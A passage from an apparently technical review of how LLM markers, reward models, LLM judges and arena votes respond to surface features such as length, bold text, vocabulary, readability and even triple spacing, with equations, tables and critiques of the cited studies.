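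This combined mark only roughly matched the staff's ranking of the assignments, with rank correlations of 0.68 at Cambridge, 0.48 at Nottingham and 0.39 at Manchester Metropolitan. All three models compressed their marks towards the middle, so a ten-point gap between two human marks shrank to 2.5 to 3 points on average. They marked first-class work (70 and above) about 12 points too low and work below 50 about 12 points too high. Warning the models about this tendency in the prompt did not improve the accuracy of any of them.

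The researchers then measured 33 features of each text. These included word count, several measures of vocabulary variety, five readability formulas, sentence length, the share of passive constructions, connecting words, and errors in spelling and grammar. Human marks correlated reliably with five of the 33: the share of rare words, two readability formulas (Flesch Reading Ease and Dale-Chall), spelling errors and grammar errors. The combined machine mark correlated reliably with 20, all in the same direction as the human marks, so the models' marks mostly tracked the same features as the staff's marks, but more closely.

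Many of these features overlap. Readability formulas contain sentence length, for instance, and the measures of vocabulary variety are close relatives. Corsi and colleagues dealt with this through principal component analysis, a method that replaces correlated features with a few weighted sums, called components, that don't correlate with one another. Six components retained 79.8% of the variation in the 33 features. The researchers then fitted this equation, once for human marks and once for each set of machine marks:

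$$m_i = a + \sum_{k=1}^{6} b_k\, c_{ik} + u_{s(i)} + e_i.$$

Here $m_i$ is the mark of assignment $i$, $c_{ik}$ is its score on component $k$, and $b_k$ is the difference in marks associated with one extra unit of that component. $u_{s(i)}$ allows for a difference in average marks between universities, and $e_i$ is the part of the mark that the equation doesn't predict. The table gives the coefficients, with an asterisk for those that differ significantly from zero. It omits two components that didn't predict marks for any students.

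| Component | Human | Combined machine | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary richness and diversity | 0.58* | 0.73* | 0.54* | 0.84* | 0.82* |
| Sentence complexity and readability | 0.01 | 0.34* | 0.38* | 0.34* | 0.29* |
| Length and information density | 0.98* | 0.84* | 0.79* | 0.91* | 0.82* |
| Conversational versus formal style | −0.52 | 0.14 | 0.34* | 0.08 | 0.00 |
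| Variation explained, including university | 11.1% | 38.5% | 32.0% | 36.5% | 32.8% |

Length predicted human marks at least as strongly as machine marks, in points on the scale, so these results don't suggest that only LLMs reward length. Human and machine marks differed most clearly on the component for sentence complexity and readability, which predicted every model's marks but had no detectable relationship with human marks (p = 0.954). The positive coefficient means that the models' marks vary with this group of features when vocabulary, length and university are held constant. It does not by itself mean that the models prefer harder prose, because the sign of a component is arbitrary.

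Sentence complexity had a small effect on the machine marks. We estimate from the component's share of the variation that a text one standard deviation higher on it got about 0.9 of a mark more from the combined machine marker, compared with about 1.9 marks for length and 2.1 for vocabulary. The estimate for human marks is imprecise. Its standard error of 0.17 gives a 95% interval from about −0.32 to 0.34, which just includes the machine coefficient. The staff may have ignored sentence complexity, or they may have given it a weight too small to detect in 608 assignments.

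Human markers elsewhere do seem to have responded to it. McNamara, in *Linguistic Features of Writing Quality*, found that higher-rated student essays were more likely to have features of difficult text and sophisticated language. None of 26 measures of cohesion, which makes a text easier to follow, correlated with the ratings. Even in Corsi and colleagues' data, two readability formulas correlated with human marks when each was considered alone. Both formulas include a measure of word difficulty, so vocabulary may explain the correlations.

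Part of the gap between 11.1% and 38.5% of variation explained comes from averaging three models. Averaging cancels some of their individual differences and keeps what they share, which makes the average easier to predict than any one model. It is fairer to compare the 11.1% with the figures for single models, which range from 32.0 to 36.5%.

Human marks are also noisier. A model that marks the same assignment five times gives nearly the same mark each time, while two academics often disagree. Corsi and colleagues cite published correlations between two markers that range from 0.47 to 0.93, and lower for some optional courses. At 0.47, about half of the variation in a single mark is noise that no feature could predict. Dividing 11.1% by 0.47 suggests that the same equation would explain about 24% of the variation in noise-free marks. This is still well below 32%, so noise probably explains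 only part of the gap.

The percentages also include differences between universities, so none of them is the share explained by the text features alone. All three chosen prompts named the university and listed the share of its assignments in each grade band. A model could therefore give Cambridge essays higher marks because the prompt implied that Cambridge marks were higher, whatever the essays were like.

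The pattern also varied by university. The machine marks correlated more strongly than the human marks with 29 of the 33 features at Manchester Metropolitan and 27 at Cambridge, but only 14 at Nottingham. A university that tested an LLM judge on Nottingham assignments could conclude that it followed surface features no more than human markers did, and be wrong about the same judge at Manchester Metropolitan.

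Using several judges would not have solved the problem, because all three models gave weight to sentence complexity, so an average of their marks does too. All three erred in the same direction on 63.4% of assignments, whereas Corsi and colleagues would have expected 18.8% if the errors had been independent. The models agreed most with each other at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with staff.

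### Ratings of summaries

People can reward different features depending on the question they are asked. Sadeghi, Milios and Rudzicz (2025) examined this in *Exploring the features used for summary evaluation by Human and GPT*, using SummEval, a collection of summaries that people had rated for relevance (how well the summary selects important content) and coherence (how well its sentences fit together). They compared these ratings with those of four OpenAI models, from the older GPT-4 to the small GPT-4.1-nano.

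Human ratings of relevance were associated with word-level counts, such as the number of words, syllables and difficult words. Human ratings of coherence were more closely associated with measures that depend on sentences, including FKGL. This difference was less clear in the GPT ratings, where word-level counts were about equally important for relevance and coherence. One possible explanation is that each model's overall assessment of a summary influenced both ratings, although Sadeghi and colleagues did not test this.

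For people and models alike, the best predictor was a measure that Sadeghi and colleagues call conditional perplexity:

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i=1}^{|S|}\log P(s_i \mid I, s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})\right).$$

Here $I$ is the source text, $s_i$ is the $i$-th token of the summary and $|S|$ is the number of tokens. The probabilities come from a small language model, Microsoft's phi-2. The value is low when someone who had just read the source could easily guess each next word of the summary. Calculating it requires a language model and the source text as well as the summary, so it is not a surface statistic. Its success shows that a scorer can correlate with word counts and still respond to the relationship between a summary and its source.

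The entropy of a summary's words was another strong predictor, and Sadeghi and colleagues conclude that GPT models rely heavily on statistical features from information theory. There is a simpler possibility. They computed entropy from the frequency of each word within the summary:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

If a summary never repeats a word, its entropy is $\log_2 n$, where $n$ is the number of words. Thirty different words give an entropy of 4.9, and sixty give 5.9. The study's simpler version of perplexity and its Gini index use the same word frequencies and likewise rise with length. A judge that only preferred longer summaries would therefore seem to respond to all three measures.

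Sadeghi and colleagues also added a hint to the prompts of three of the models, listing the metrics that had correlated best with human ratings. The hint for coherence included FKGL and three other readability formulas. The correlation with human ratings of coherence rose from 0.35 to 0.40 for GPT-4.1-nano, from 0.26 to 0.32 for GPT-4.1-mini and from 0.21 to 0.22 for GPT-4o-mini. On relevance, no correlation rose by more than 0.02.

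These gains are small, and the study did not test an irrelevant hint as a control. The judges were told to treat readability formulas as important, whereas Cachola and colleagues told theirs not to use them. The gains also illustrate a problem with tuning judges to match people. If human raters of coherence were reacting to sentence length, the hint would make the judge agree with them more without making it better at recognising coherence.

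### Bold text, length and vocabulary in French votes

Votes between two answers to the same prompt hold the topic constant. Zilinskas and colleagues analysed 137,293 French votes from Compar:IA in which the user picked a winner. Some users continued the conversation after voting, so the researchers reconstructed the text each user could see when voting and counted features only in that text.

Their method, style control, extends the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced it in 2024 for the ranking site now called LMArena, adapting the length correction of an automatic benchmark, AlpacaEval. The probability that answer A beats answer B becomes

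$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f\, \Delta f\Big).$$

$\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two language models that wrote the answers. $\Delta f$ is the difference between the answers in feature $f$, such as the number of bold phrases, divided by the standard deviation of that difference across all votes. $\gamma_f$ is the weight of the feature. With the last term, which the ordinary model lacks, a language model gets less credit for wins that its formatting or length would predict.

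Zilinskas and colleagues report each weight as a change in the odds of winning. In the full analysis of 127,092 votes and 116 language models, one standard deviation more bold text went with 11.0% higher odds, equivalent to a 52.6% chance of winning instead of 50% between otherwise even answers. Vocabulary variety, measured by MATTR, had the largest positive association, with 16.8% higher odds (a 53.9% chance). Length went with 8.3% higher odds (52.0%) and was almost unrelated to MATTR in these data.

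Readability added little. Average sentence length was not significant, and neither were FKGL or a reading-ease formula designed for French. Coleman-Liau had a small positive estimate of 3.4%, but the three readability formulas overlap so much that Zilinskas and colleagues decline to interpret it. Answers with a larger share of long sentences did slightly worse, with 3.6% lower odds. FKGL and Coleman-Liau were designed for English, so their results are less informative about how readable the French answers were.

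How much a feature seems to matter depends on which other features are in the equation. The next table shows the change in the odds for each kind of formatting alone, then with the other kinds added, then with length and language features added too. All figures control for which language models wrote the answers.

| Feature | By itself | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
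| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| List items | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |

The last column uses a slightly smaller set of votes and limits the influence of extreme values, but this hardly matters for bold, whose middle figure would be 20.4% on the same basis. The numbers fall mainly because long answers tend to have headings, lists and bold phrases all at once. If lists nearly always come with bold text, few votes are between answers that differ in their use of lists but have the same amount of bold, and only those votes can isolate the effect of lists.

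The estimate for length has the same problem. The equation also includes the plain type-token ratio (TTR), which has an estimate of −26.3%. Much of this probably reflects length, because longer answers have a lower TTR and tend to win. When the researchers added length to formatting alone, it had the largest coefficient, but that coefficient shrank substantially once the equation included TTR and the other language features. The 8.3% estimate for length therefore can't be taken as the whole advantage of a longer answer.

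Some associations came mostly from differences between language models. When the researchers did not control for which model wrote each answer, longer sentences went with 23.7% higher odds of winning, which could be taken to mean that French users like complex sentences. When they did, the figure fell to 2.3%, which is not distinguishable from zero. In these data, models that write longer sentences tend to win more votes, but a model's longer-sentence answers do hardly any better than its other answers.

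### Quality that nobody measured

Including the identity of the language models removes differences in their average quality, but not differences between answers by the same model. If a model formats its answers best when it knows the subject, users who care only about content will still prefer the formatted ones. In a simplified version of the equation, let the log-odds of winning be $\alpha Q + \gamma F$, where $Q$ is an answer's advantage in quality and $F$ is its advantage in formatting. If nobody measures quality and it tends to rise with formatting, so that $Q = \delta F$ plus unrelated variation, then the weight that a regression assigns to formatting is approximately

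$$\gamma + \alpha\delta.$$

The votes measure only the combined effect of formatting itself and of the quality that happens to come with it. More votes would make the estimate of that combined effect more precise but would not separate its two parts.

The Compar:IA data suggest that both terms matter, or at least that users don't reward formatting indiscriminately. Code blocks were associated with 13.1% higher odds for programming requests and 6.1% lower odds for writing tasks. The estimate for bold text was positive in all 14 subject areas that the researchers examined separately, but negative for translations, where emphasis has no obvious purpose. The translation estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The task labels come from keyword rules that nobody has validated, so these differences are only suggestive.

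Among answers shorter than the median, one standard deviation more length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with 6.3% among longer answers. We would expect this pattern if users want a complete answer but care little about text beyond that. It could also arise if users simply prefer more words but stop noticing the difference in long answers.

Bold text seemed to matter less after longer conversations. Its advantage was 15.8% when users voted after one exchange and 3.1% when they voted after two or more. The advantage of varied vocabulary fell only from 16.2% to 13.7%. Perhaps bold text influences users less once they have seen more of both models. But users chose whether to continue, and those who did may have had different requests or standards from the start.

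### What happens to the rankings

Each of these associations is small in a single vote. Adding length and language features to the formatting analysis raised the share of votes that the equation classified correctly from 63.5% to only 64.2%. But the full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking. GPT-5.3 rose by 43 places, while gpt-oss-120b, a heavy user of formatting, fell by 48.

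Rankings can change this much because a model's style is the same in thousands of votes. Compar:IA uses a scale on which 400 points correspond to tenfold odds of winning. A model whose answers always had one standard deviation more bold text than its opponents' would gain

$$400 \times \log_{10}(1.11) \approx 18$$

points from that feature alone. The gain would not average out over more votes, and where many models have similar ratings, 18 points can be worth several places.

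The public leaderboard applies style control by default. On 27 July 2026, applying it moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Many people would find the adjusted order more plausible, but they would be judging it by their existing beliefs about the models.

A better check is to compare both rankings with tests that don't depend on votes. Zilinskas and colleagues used seven capability benchmarks, including the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Across the 38 models scored on this index, its rank correlation with the unadjusted Compar:IA ranking was 0.72. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation to 0.70, and also adjusting for length and language lowered it to 0.64. The formatting adjustment lowered the correlation with all seven benchmarks, and the full adjustment lowered it with six.

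None of these differences from the unadjusted ranking is statistically decisive, and the comparison omits some of the models that moved most, including GPT-5.3. Mathematics and programming benchmarks are also an imperfect standard for a site where people ask for recipes and career advice. An adjusted ranking could better reflect which answers help these people and still agree less with the benchmarks. But the results don't support the assumption that adjusting for style brings a ranking closer to capability. Models with higher unadjusted ratings use more formatting on average, so the adjustment may be removing some evidence of quality.

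Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that arenas publish both rankings side by side and describe exactly what the adjustment removes. They also recommend showing users the same content with randomly varied formatting. Formatting would then be unrelated to quality, so $\delta$ in the formula above would be zero and the votes would measure the effect of formatting itself.

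## Experiments that change one feature of a text and rescore it

Testing randomly varied formatting on a voting site would take thousands of visitors, but the same kind of experiment is easy to run with an automated scorer. Researchers have a language model rewrite a response to add or remove one feature, then score both versions. The original and the rewrite form an edited pair. They answer the same prompt with mostly the same content, so a gap between their scores should come from the feature and not from how much the writer knew.

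### From edited pairs to a measure of bias

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, average these gaps. They define a reward model's bias strength towards a feature $A$ as

$$B_R(A) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{i}\big[R(x, y^i_{A=1}) - R(x, y^i_{A=0})\big],$$

where $y^i_{A=1}$ and $y^i_{A=0}$ are the versions of response $i$ to prompt $x$ with and without the feature, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. Suppose that adding a closing summary to three answers changes their rewards by +0.6, +0.2 and −0.2. The bias strength is then +0.2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a lead of that size gives the version with the summary a 55% chance of winning.

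An LLM judge that picks the better of two texts gives no scores to subtract, so experiments measure the share of pairs in which it picks the version with the feature, counting ties as half. For a judge with no preference, that share would be 0.5.

Both measures show whether a scorer reacts to a feature, but not whether it should. Readers may want the closing summary, and a scorer that ignored it would then be wrong. To find out, researchers need to have people choose between the same pairs of texts. Asking people whether they like summaries in general is not enough, because the summaries in these pairs may be unusually helpful or empty.

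### Side effects of rewriting

A language model asked to change one feature of a text often changes others. Reber and colleagues showed this by adding typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then telling GPT-4o to make the reviews begin with a consonant and change nothing else. The first letter should not affect the reward. But for one review with typos in 30% of its words, the reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6 because GPT-4o had also corrected the spelling. Comparing the two versions would therefore wrongly suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by two points.

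Their remedy, RATE, is to rewrite the text a second time. GPT-4o turned the corrected review back into one that begins with a vowel, and this version also scored −5.6. Both rewrites have clean spelling, so the difference between them is zero, as it should be. For a response $y$ that has the feature, the difference is

$$\delta = R\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big),$$

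where $\mathrm{Re}(y,0)$ is a rewrite without the feature and the outer $\mathrm{Re}(\cdot,1)$ puts the feature back. For a response that lacks the feature, the rewriter adds it first and then removes it. The original text drops out of the calculation. As Reber and colleagues added more typos, the estimate from single rewrites moved further from zero, while the RATE estimate stayed close to it. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost them about $60.

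The errors are guaranteed to cancel only if the side effects don't depend on the direction of the edit and change the reward by the same amount whether or not the text has the feature. Correcting typos meets the first condition, because GPT-4o does it in both directions, but other side effects may not. *RewardExplainer* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini rated the quality of ordinary rewrites at an average of 9.38 out of 10 when they added a feature and 7.97 when they removed one. If removing a feature has larger side effects than adding it, some of those effects will remain in RATE's estimate.

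Several leading reward models seemed to favour length much more when Reber and colleagues simply compared the average rewards of long and short responses than they did under RATE. They suggest that length bias in reward models may be mainly an artifact of the simple comparison. However, even a small effect of length on reward can be an error if readers prefer the shorter version.

### Five features compared with human choices

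Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, made RATE pairs and asked people to choose between the two answers in each. They studied length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with and flattering the user) and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions and rewrote each answer twice, first to amplify the feature and then to remove it again. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers labelled the vagueness pairs themselves because judging them required knowledge of language technology.

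Their two measures are

$$\mathrm{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i, \qquad \mathrm{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - h_i|,$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if the scorer prefers the amplified version of pair $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $h_i$ is the same for the human majority. Skew is how often the scorer picks the amplified version, and miscalibration is how often it disagrees with people. A scorer could match people's skew exactly and still have 100% miscalibration, if it picked the flattering version in one half of the pairs and people picked it in the other half. Unlike bias strength, skew ignores the size of the difference, so a lead of 0.01 points counts as much as a lead of three.

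Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models, all trained on a public collection of preference pairs called Skywork, and three LLM judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, but the features differed greatly:

- **Structure:** The reward models picked the more structured version 89.5% of the time. People picked it about as often, and the two disagreed on only 12.6% of pairs.
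- **Length:** The reward models picked the longer version 60.1% of the time and people 33.7%.
- **Vagueness:** The reward models picked the vaguer version about 61% of the time and disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs.
- **Sycophancy:** People picked the more agreeable version about half the time and the reward models slightly less often. The LLM judges picked it in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs.

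Of the two preferences, only the one for length conflicted with human choices, although it was much weaker than the one for structure. Without the human comparison, the strong preference for structure would have looked like the worst fault. The result also fits what Reber and colleagues found, since a 60% preference is not far from indifference.

The human labels for length are unreliable, however. We calculate from the published agreement rates that all three people agreed on only about a sixth of the length pairs, compared with a third of the jargon pairs and more than half of the vagueness pairs. Three people choosing at random between two texts would all agree on a quarter of the pairs, or fewer if they sometimes declared a tie, as these people could. The overall figure of 33.7% is still informative because it averages over many votes, but the majority verdict on any single length pair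 is weak evidence.

The vagueness edits may also have changed other features of the text. In the example that Bharadwaj and colleagues print, the specific answer is continuous prose and the vague one is a series of labelled points. A reward model that rewards structure might score the vague answer higher because of its layout.

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs to see where the preferences might come from. When only one response in a pair was structured, it was the preferred one 65.5% of the time. On the edited pairs, the amount of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices. They conclude that the models exaggerate slight patterns in their training data.

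### Jargon

Of the five features, jargon is the closest to reading level. In one example, "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight" becomes a sentence that begins "Physical activity facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". We calculate a Flesch-Kincaid grade level of 7.6 for the original and 29.7 for the jargon version.

The reward models scored the version with more jargon higher in 47.5% of pairs, while people preferred it in 20.9%. The models therefore showed almost no overall preference between the two versions, even though people clearly preferred the plainer one.

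They were also poor at telling which answers were better with jargon. A reward model whose choices had nothing to do with people's, but which had the same overall rates, would disagree with them on

$$0.475 \times 0.791 + 0.525 \times 0.209 = 48.5\%$$

of pairs. The actual figure was above 50%. At best, with these rates, it could have been 26.6%.

In the training data, responses with jargon beat responses without it 54.4% of the time, but people judging the edited pairs more often chose the version without jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people notice a feature more when it is the main difference between two texts. Another possible explanation is that jargon in ordinary data often comes from writers who know the subject, or appears in answers to technical questions, where it belongs. The edited pairs remove both advantages, because the content stays the same and the questions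 are ordinary ones from a public chatbot site.

These edits did not isolate vocabulary, though. The instruction for adding jargon was to write text that will "resonate with a technically proficient audience", while the instruction for removing it was to use language that non-experts can easily understand. The two versions may differ in how much they explain as well as in their words. RATE cannot cancel this difference, because the difference depends on the direction of the edit. In the exercise example, the version with jargon is also longer (16 words against 9). People may have rejected the jargon versions for their hard words, their lack of explanation or their extra length.

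### A search for preferences nobody suspected

Bharadwaj and colleagues chose their five features in advance, but Wang and colleagues also automated this choice, to find preferences that nobody had thought to test. They applied their method to Skywork-V2-8B, which then ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models.

The search starts with invented user prompts on 20 topics, such as Python debugging, how-to guides and conspiracy theories. Six language models answer the prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an LLM proposes features that seem more common in the high-scoring ones. The program then repeats four steps for five rounds:

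1. A language model rewrites responses to add each proposed feature.
2. The reward model and an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compare the versions.
3. The program keeps the features that best combine a high bias strength in the reward model with a low win rate from the judge.
4. An LLM proposes variations on the features that remain.

Wang and colleagues use the judge in place of human raters. They count a feature as a bias if the reward model favours it but the judge picks it less than half the time.

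To save money, the search used only GPT-5-mini to rewrite texts. The final tests also used Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, because an effect that appeared with only one rewriting model might come from the way that model rewrites. A feature passed if its effect was statistically significant with at least two of the three rewriting models. The search produced 17 candidate features from 7 of the 20 topics. On new prompts, 10 of the 17 passed for both the reward model and the judge.

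The strangest finding was that the reward model often gave higher scores to text with three spaces between words instead of one. The search reached this by accident, after one of the sampled answers happened to contain a typo. An LLM proposed spelling errors as a feature, and when that failed it proposed variations:

| Feature | Bias strength of reward model | Judge's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Minor spelling errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
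| Repeated words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 0.22 |
| Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 0.03 |

A lead of 0.41 corresponds to a 60% chance of winning. The preference appeared in most conversational topics, but not all. The edit is unusually well controlled because it changes no words. It also leaves word count and FKGL unchanged, so a study comparing scores with the usual text statistics would not have found this preference.

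Another candidate was a brief, unsourced quotation from a named official, added to answers about events that never happened. Wang and colleagues suspected a more general problem, so they tested invented details of any kind. These raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, which corresponds to a 93% chance of winning, but the judge picked the answers containing them in only 15.6% of pairs.

Some preferences depended on the prompt. Across 512 varied prompts, bold text was the only one of seven formatting features that the reward model favoured. Across 64 requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists. A test that averaged over all kinds of prompts would have missed this preference for lists. The preference could be reasonable, because a person following instructions may well want numbered steps.

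Wang and colleagues checked whether their edits worked as intended. For 16 of the 17 candidate features, more than 90% of the rewritten responses contained the feature, and GPT-5-mini gave most pairs 9 or 10 out of 10 for changing nothing else. Some examples seem to change more than these grades suggest. One feature was advising distressed users to see a mental health professional. Adding this advice to a five-word refusal brings it to 18 words, so a reward model that favours longer responses would score the new version higher.

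This example also shows the risk of using an LLM judge in place of people, since some people might welcome the advice. The judge may have hidden proxies of its own, in which case a disagreement between it and the reward model doesn't show which is wrong. For triple spaces and invented facts, it is hard to imagine people agreeing with the reward model.

The search probably missed other preferences. When the researchers planted artificial preferences in a reward model, the LLM that proposes features was best at finding them if some of the sampled answers had the feature and others lacked it. It cannot identify a feature that none of the answers contain, though later variations may lead to one, as they did with triple spaces.

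### Do LLM judges still favour longer answers?

Two studies seem to contradict each other on the "verbosity bias" of LLM judges. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured it in 21 judges and got less than 0.011 for every one. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five of those 21 judges and got between 0.24 and 0.44 for three of them, so the choice of models does not explain the difference.

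Soumik had Gemini 2.5 Flash write short answers to 50 questions, averaging 64 words, and expand them to an average of 178 words. The expanded versions were supposed to elaborate without adding new facts. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge picked the longer answer minus the share in which it picked the shorter one. A score of +0.44 could mean that the judge picked the longer answer in 72% of pairs and the shorter one in 28%.

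Norman and colleagues took existing pairs of MT-Bench answers written by different chat models and, without editing them, calculated the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict.

| Judge | Padded pairs, simple prompt | Padded pairs, reasoning and rubric | Correlation on existing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 0.0025 |
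| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 0.0035 |

The two measures give different results because they are applied to different texts, not because they use different units. On the same texts, they would give the same number if every pair had the same difference in length, the longer answer came first half the time, and the judge neither declared ties nor favoured a position. Answers from different chat models vary in accuracy and completeness, which can decide the verdict regardless of length. In a padded pair, the answers differ in almost nothing but length. A correlation near zero could therefore come from a judge that ignores length, or from one that prefers longer answers but is given pairs where the shorter answer tends to be better.

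The correlations are also suspiciously small. MT-Bench has 2,391 pairs, and in a sample that size, a judge unaffected by length would typically show a correlation of around 0.02 in either direction by chance. All 21 correlations are about half that size or smaller. One possible cause is that the procedure presents each pair in both orders. If the calculation did not reverse the length difference when the answers swapped places, the effect of any length preference would largely cancel out. Norman and colleagues warn that their result covers a single prompt and a single measure, and does not show that verbosity bias is gone.

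Soumik tested only 50 pairs, so each score has a margin of error of up to about 0.27. The preferences of Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are still clear, but Claude's apparent preference for shorter answers could be chance. In 16 pairs the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original, so Soumik had to score verdicts by actual length. The study also assumes that the correct verdict is a tie without collecting human judgments of these pairs, and some readers might value the elaboration.

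A further test suggests that the judges respond to completeness. Soumik took 25 thorough answers averaging 485 words and cut them to about 40% of their length. All five judges preferred the complete answer in at least 88% of pairs. With the simple prompt, GPT-4o and Claude therefore seemed to reward length only when it added content. But prompting them to reason step by step and score answers on a rubric that includes completeness moved both towards the longer answer, even when the extra length was padding.

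Bharadwaj and colleagues compared three judges with human choices, and their results agree with Soumik's. The judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. Some judges probably still favour padding, by an amount that depends on the model and the prompt. Newer judges such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 appear only in the study by Norman and colleagues, which provides little evidence of how they would score padded answers.

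Formatting had a larger effect than length in Soumik's experiments. Given the same content in Markdown and in plain prose, four of the five judges favoured Markdown, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76, while GPT-4o scored +0.10. On 30 of these pairs, two people chose Markdown 57% of the time and the four judges between 73% and 97%. The human figure is rough, since one of the two people was Soumik and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs. The preference varied by subject. Claude always chose Markdown for mathematics and had no overall preference in creative writing, where GPT-4o leaned towards prose.

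### Sentence complexity and reading level

No published experiment seems to have changed only sentence complexity, or only reading level, and then had a reward model or LLM judge rescore the text, so the correlations between sentence complexity and machine marks on university assignments have not been directly tested. Reber and colleagues estimated the effect of "complexity" on several reward models, using responses from the HelpSteer dataset. The effect was much smaller under RATE than in a simple comparison. They also noted that NCSOFT, a reward model designed to remove length bias and other faults, may have come to penalise complexity by accident. But "complexity" here can cover difficult ideas as well as difficult sentences.

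In *Beyond Agreement*, Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to write a simpler and a more complex version of essays by learners of English. In one example, a student describes a plan to open a shop. The simpler version begins "In the next few years, I plan to save money and work hard", while the complex version opens with an "ambition" to "accumulate sufficient capital" and "inaugurate my own boutique". We calculate grade levels of 2.2 and 17.3 for the two opening sentences.

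Both small models trained to mark essays and general LLMs such as GPT-4 responded to these changes. The marking criteria for such essays explicitly reward varied vocabulary and sentence structure, so this response is not evidence of a hidden proxy. The same response would be a fault in an LLM judge scoring medical advice written for the public.

GPT-4 Turbo's edits changed vocabulary and sentence structure together, and in the complex versions vocabulary changed more. The edits also corrected the students' errors, so part of any difference in score from the original essay may reflect better spelling and grammar. Wang, Hu and Zhao made a separate version with only the errors corrected, which is a better baseline for judging the effect of complexity.

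Duffy and U'Ren rewrote passages for Navy recruits, changing words and sentence length separately. Scoring those passages with a reward model would show which change affects the score. But it is difficult to shorten sentences without altering anything else. Splitting the sentence about the burned tree also removed a logical connection. A scorer that preferred the original might be responding to its length or to that connection, and finding out which would require an edit that keeps the connection in both versions.

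## Where the preference for surface features comes from: training data and model internals

No one designed the reward models in these experiments to favour length, bold text or triple spaces. One possible source of these preferences is the people who chose between the responses, since raters may like long answers. Another is the responses themselves, because the better ones in a dataset may be longer for some unrelated reason. Reward models are also built from language models, which already have tendencies of their own before any training on preference pairs.

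### From a small edge to a strong correlation

Singhal and colleagues found that balancing the training pairs by length removed the correlation between reward and length on WebGPT and Stack but barely helped on RLCD. All their reward models started from the same 7-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Dataset | Longer response wins | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Accuracy, balanced | Correlation, balanced |
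|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 | 52.6% | −0.13 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 | 61.9% | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 | 73.1% | 0.62 |

WebGPT has the smallest edge for longer responses and the highest correlation. This is possible because the correlation depends on what else the reward model responds to. Suppose the reward is $wL + v$, where $L$ is length, scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, and $v$ is everything else, unrelated to length and with a standard deviation of $s$. Then

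$$\text{correlation} = \frac{w}{\sqrt{w^2+s^2}}.$$

The result is 0.71 whenever $w$ equals $s$, whether both are 0.1 or both are 10. A correlation of 0.72 therefore means length can account for about half of the variation in reward among responses to one prompt, even if the length bonus is small. On WebGPT, the reward model was only slightly more accurate than a rule that always picks the longer response, so it had apparently learned little besides length.

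### Why reward models learn length first

The Bradley-Terry loss favours features that point the same way in many pairs. As a simplification, let the reward be a weighted sum of features, $r=\sum_k w_k f_k$. Each pair then changes the weight $w_k$ in proportion to

$$\sigma(-\Delta)\,\big[f_k(y_c)-f_k(y_r)\big],$$

where $\Delta$ is the chosen response's current lead over the rejected one. At the start of training all leads are near zero, so the first factor is about 0.5 for every pair and only the features matter.

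In 1,000 pairs like those in WebGPT, the longer response wins 557 times and loses 443 times. During training, each win raises the reward model's weight on length and each loss lowers it. If the differences in length are all similar, most of these changes cancel out, leaving a net 114 that raise the weight. If 300 of the pairs are decided by factual errors, each about a different fact, knowing the capital of Australia helps with only one of them. The changes from these pairs add up only if the language model already has an internal feature for "this contains an error", and such a feature will be much noisier than a word count.

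If length were the only feature, its weight would stop growing once the longer response scored $\ln(0.557/0.443) = 0.23$ points higher, because the predicted chance of winning would then match the data. On RLCD, the gap would be 0.54 points. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies the same model to raters whose condition at the time affects their choices. If their condition raises the chance of preferring one kind of response from 50% to 53%, the reward shifts by 0.12 points. A larger dataset tends to cancel out random mistakes, but not a consistent shift like this one.

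### Confident predictions follow length

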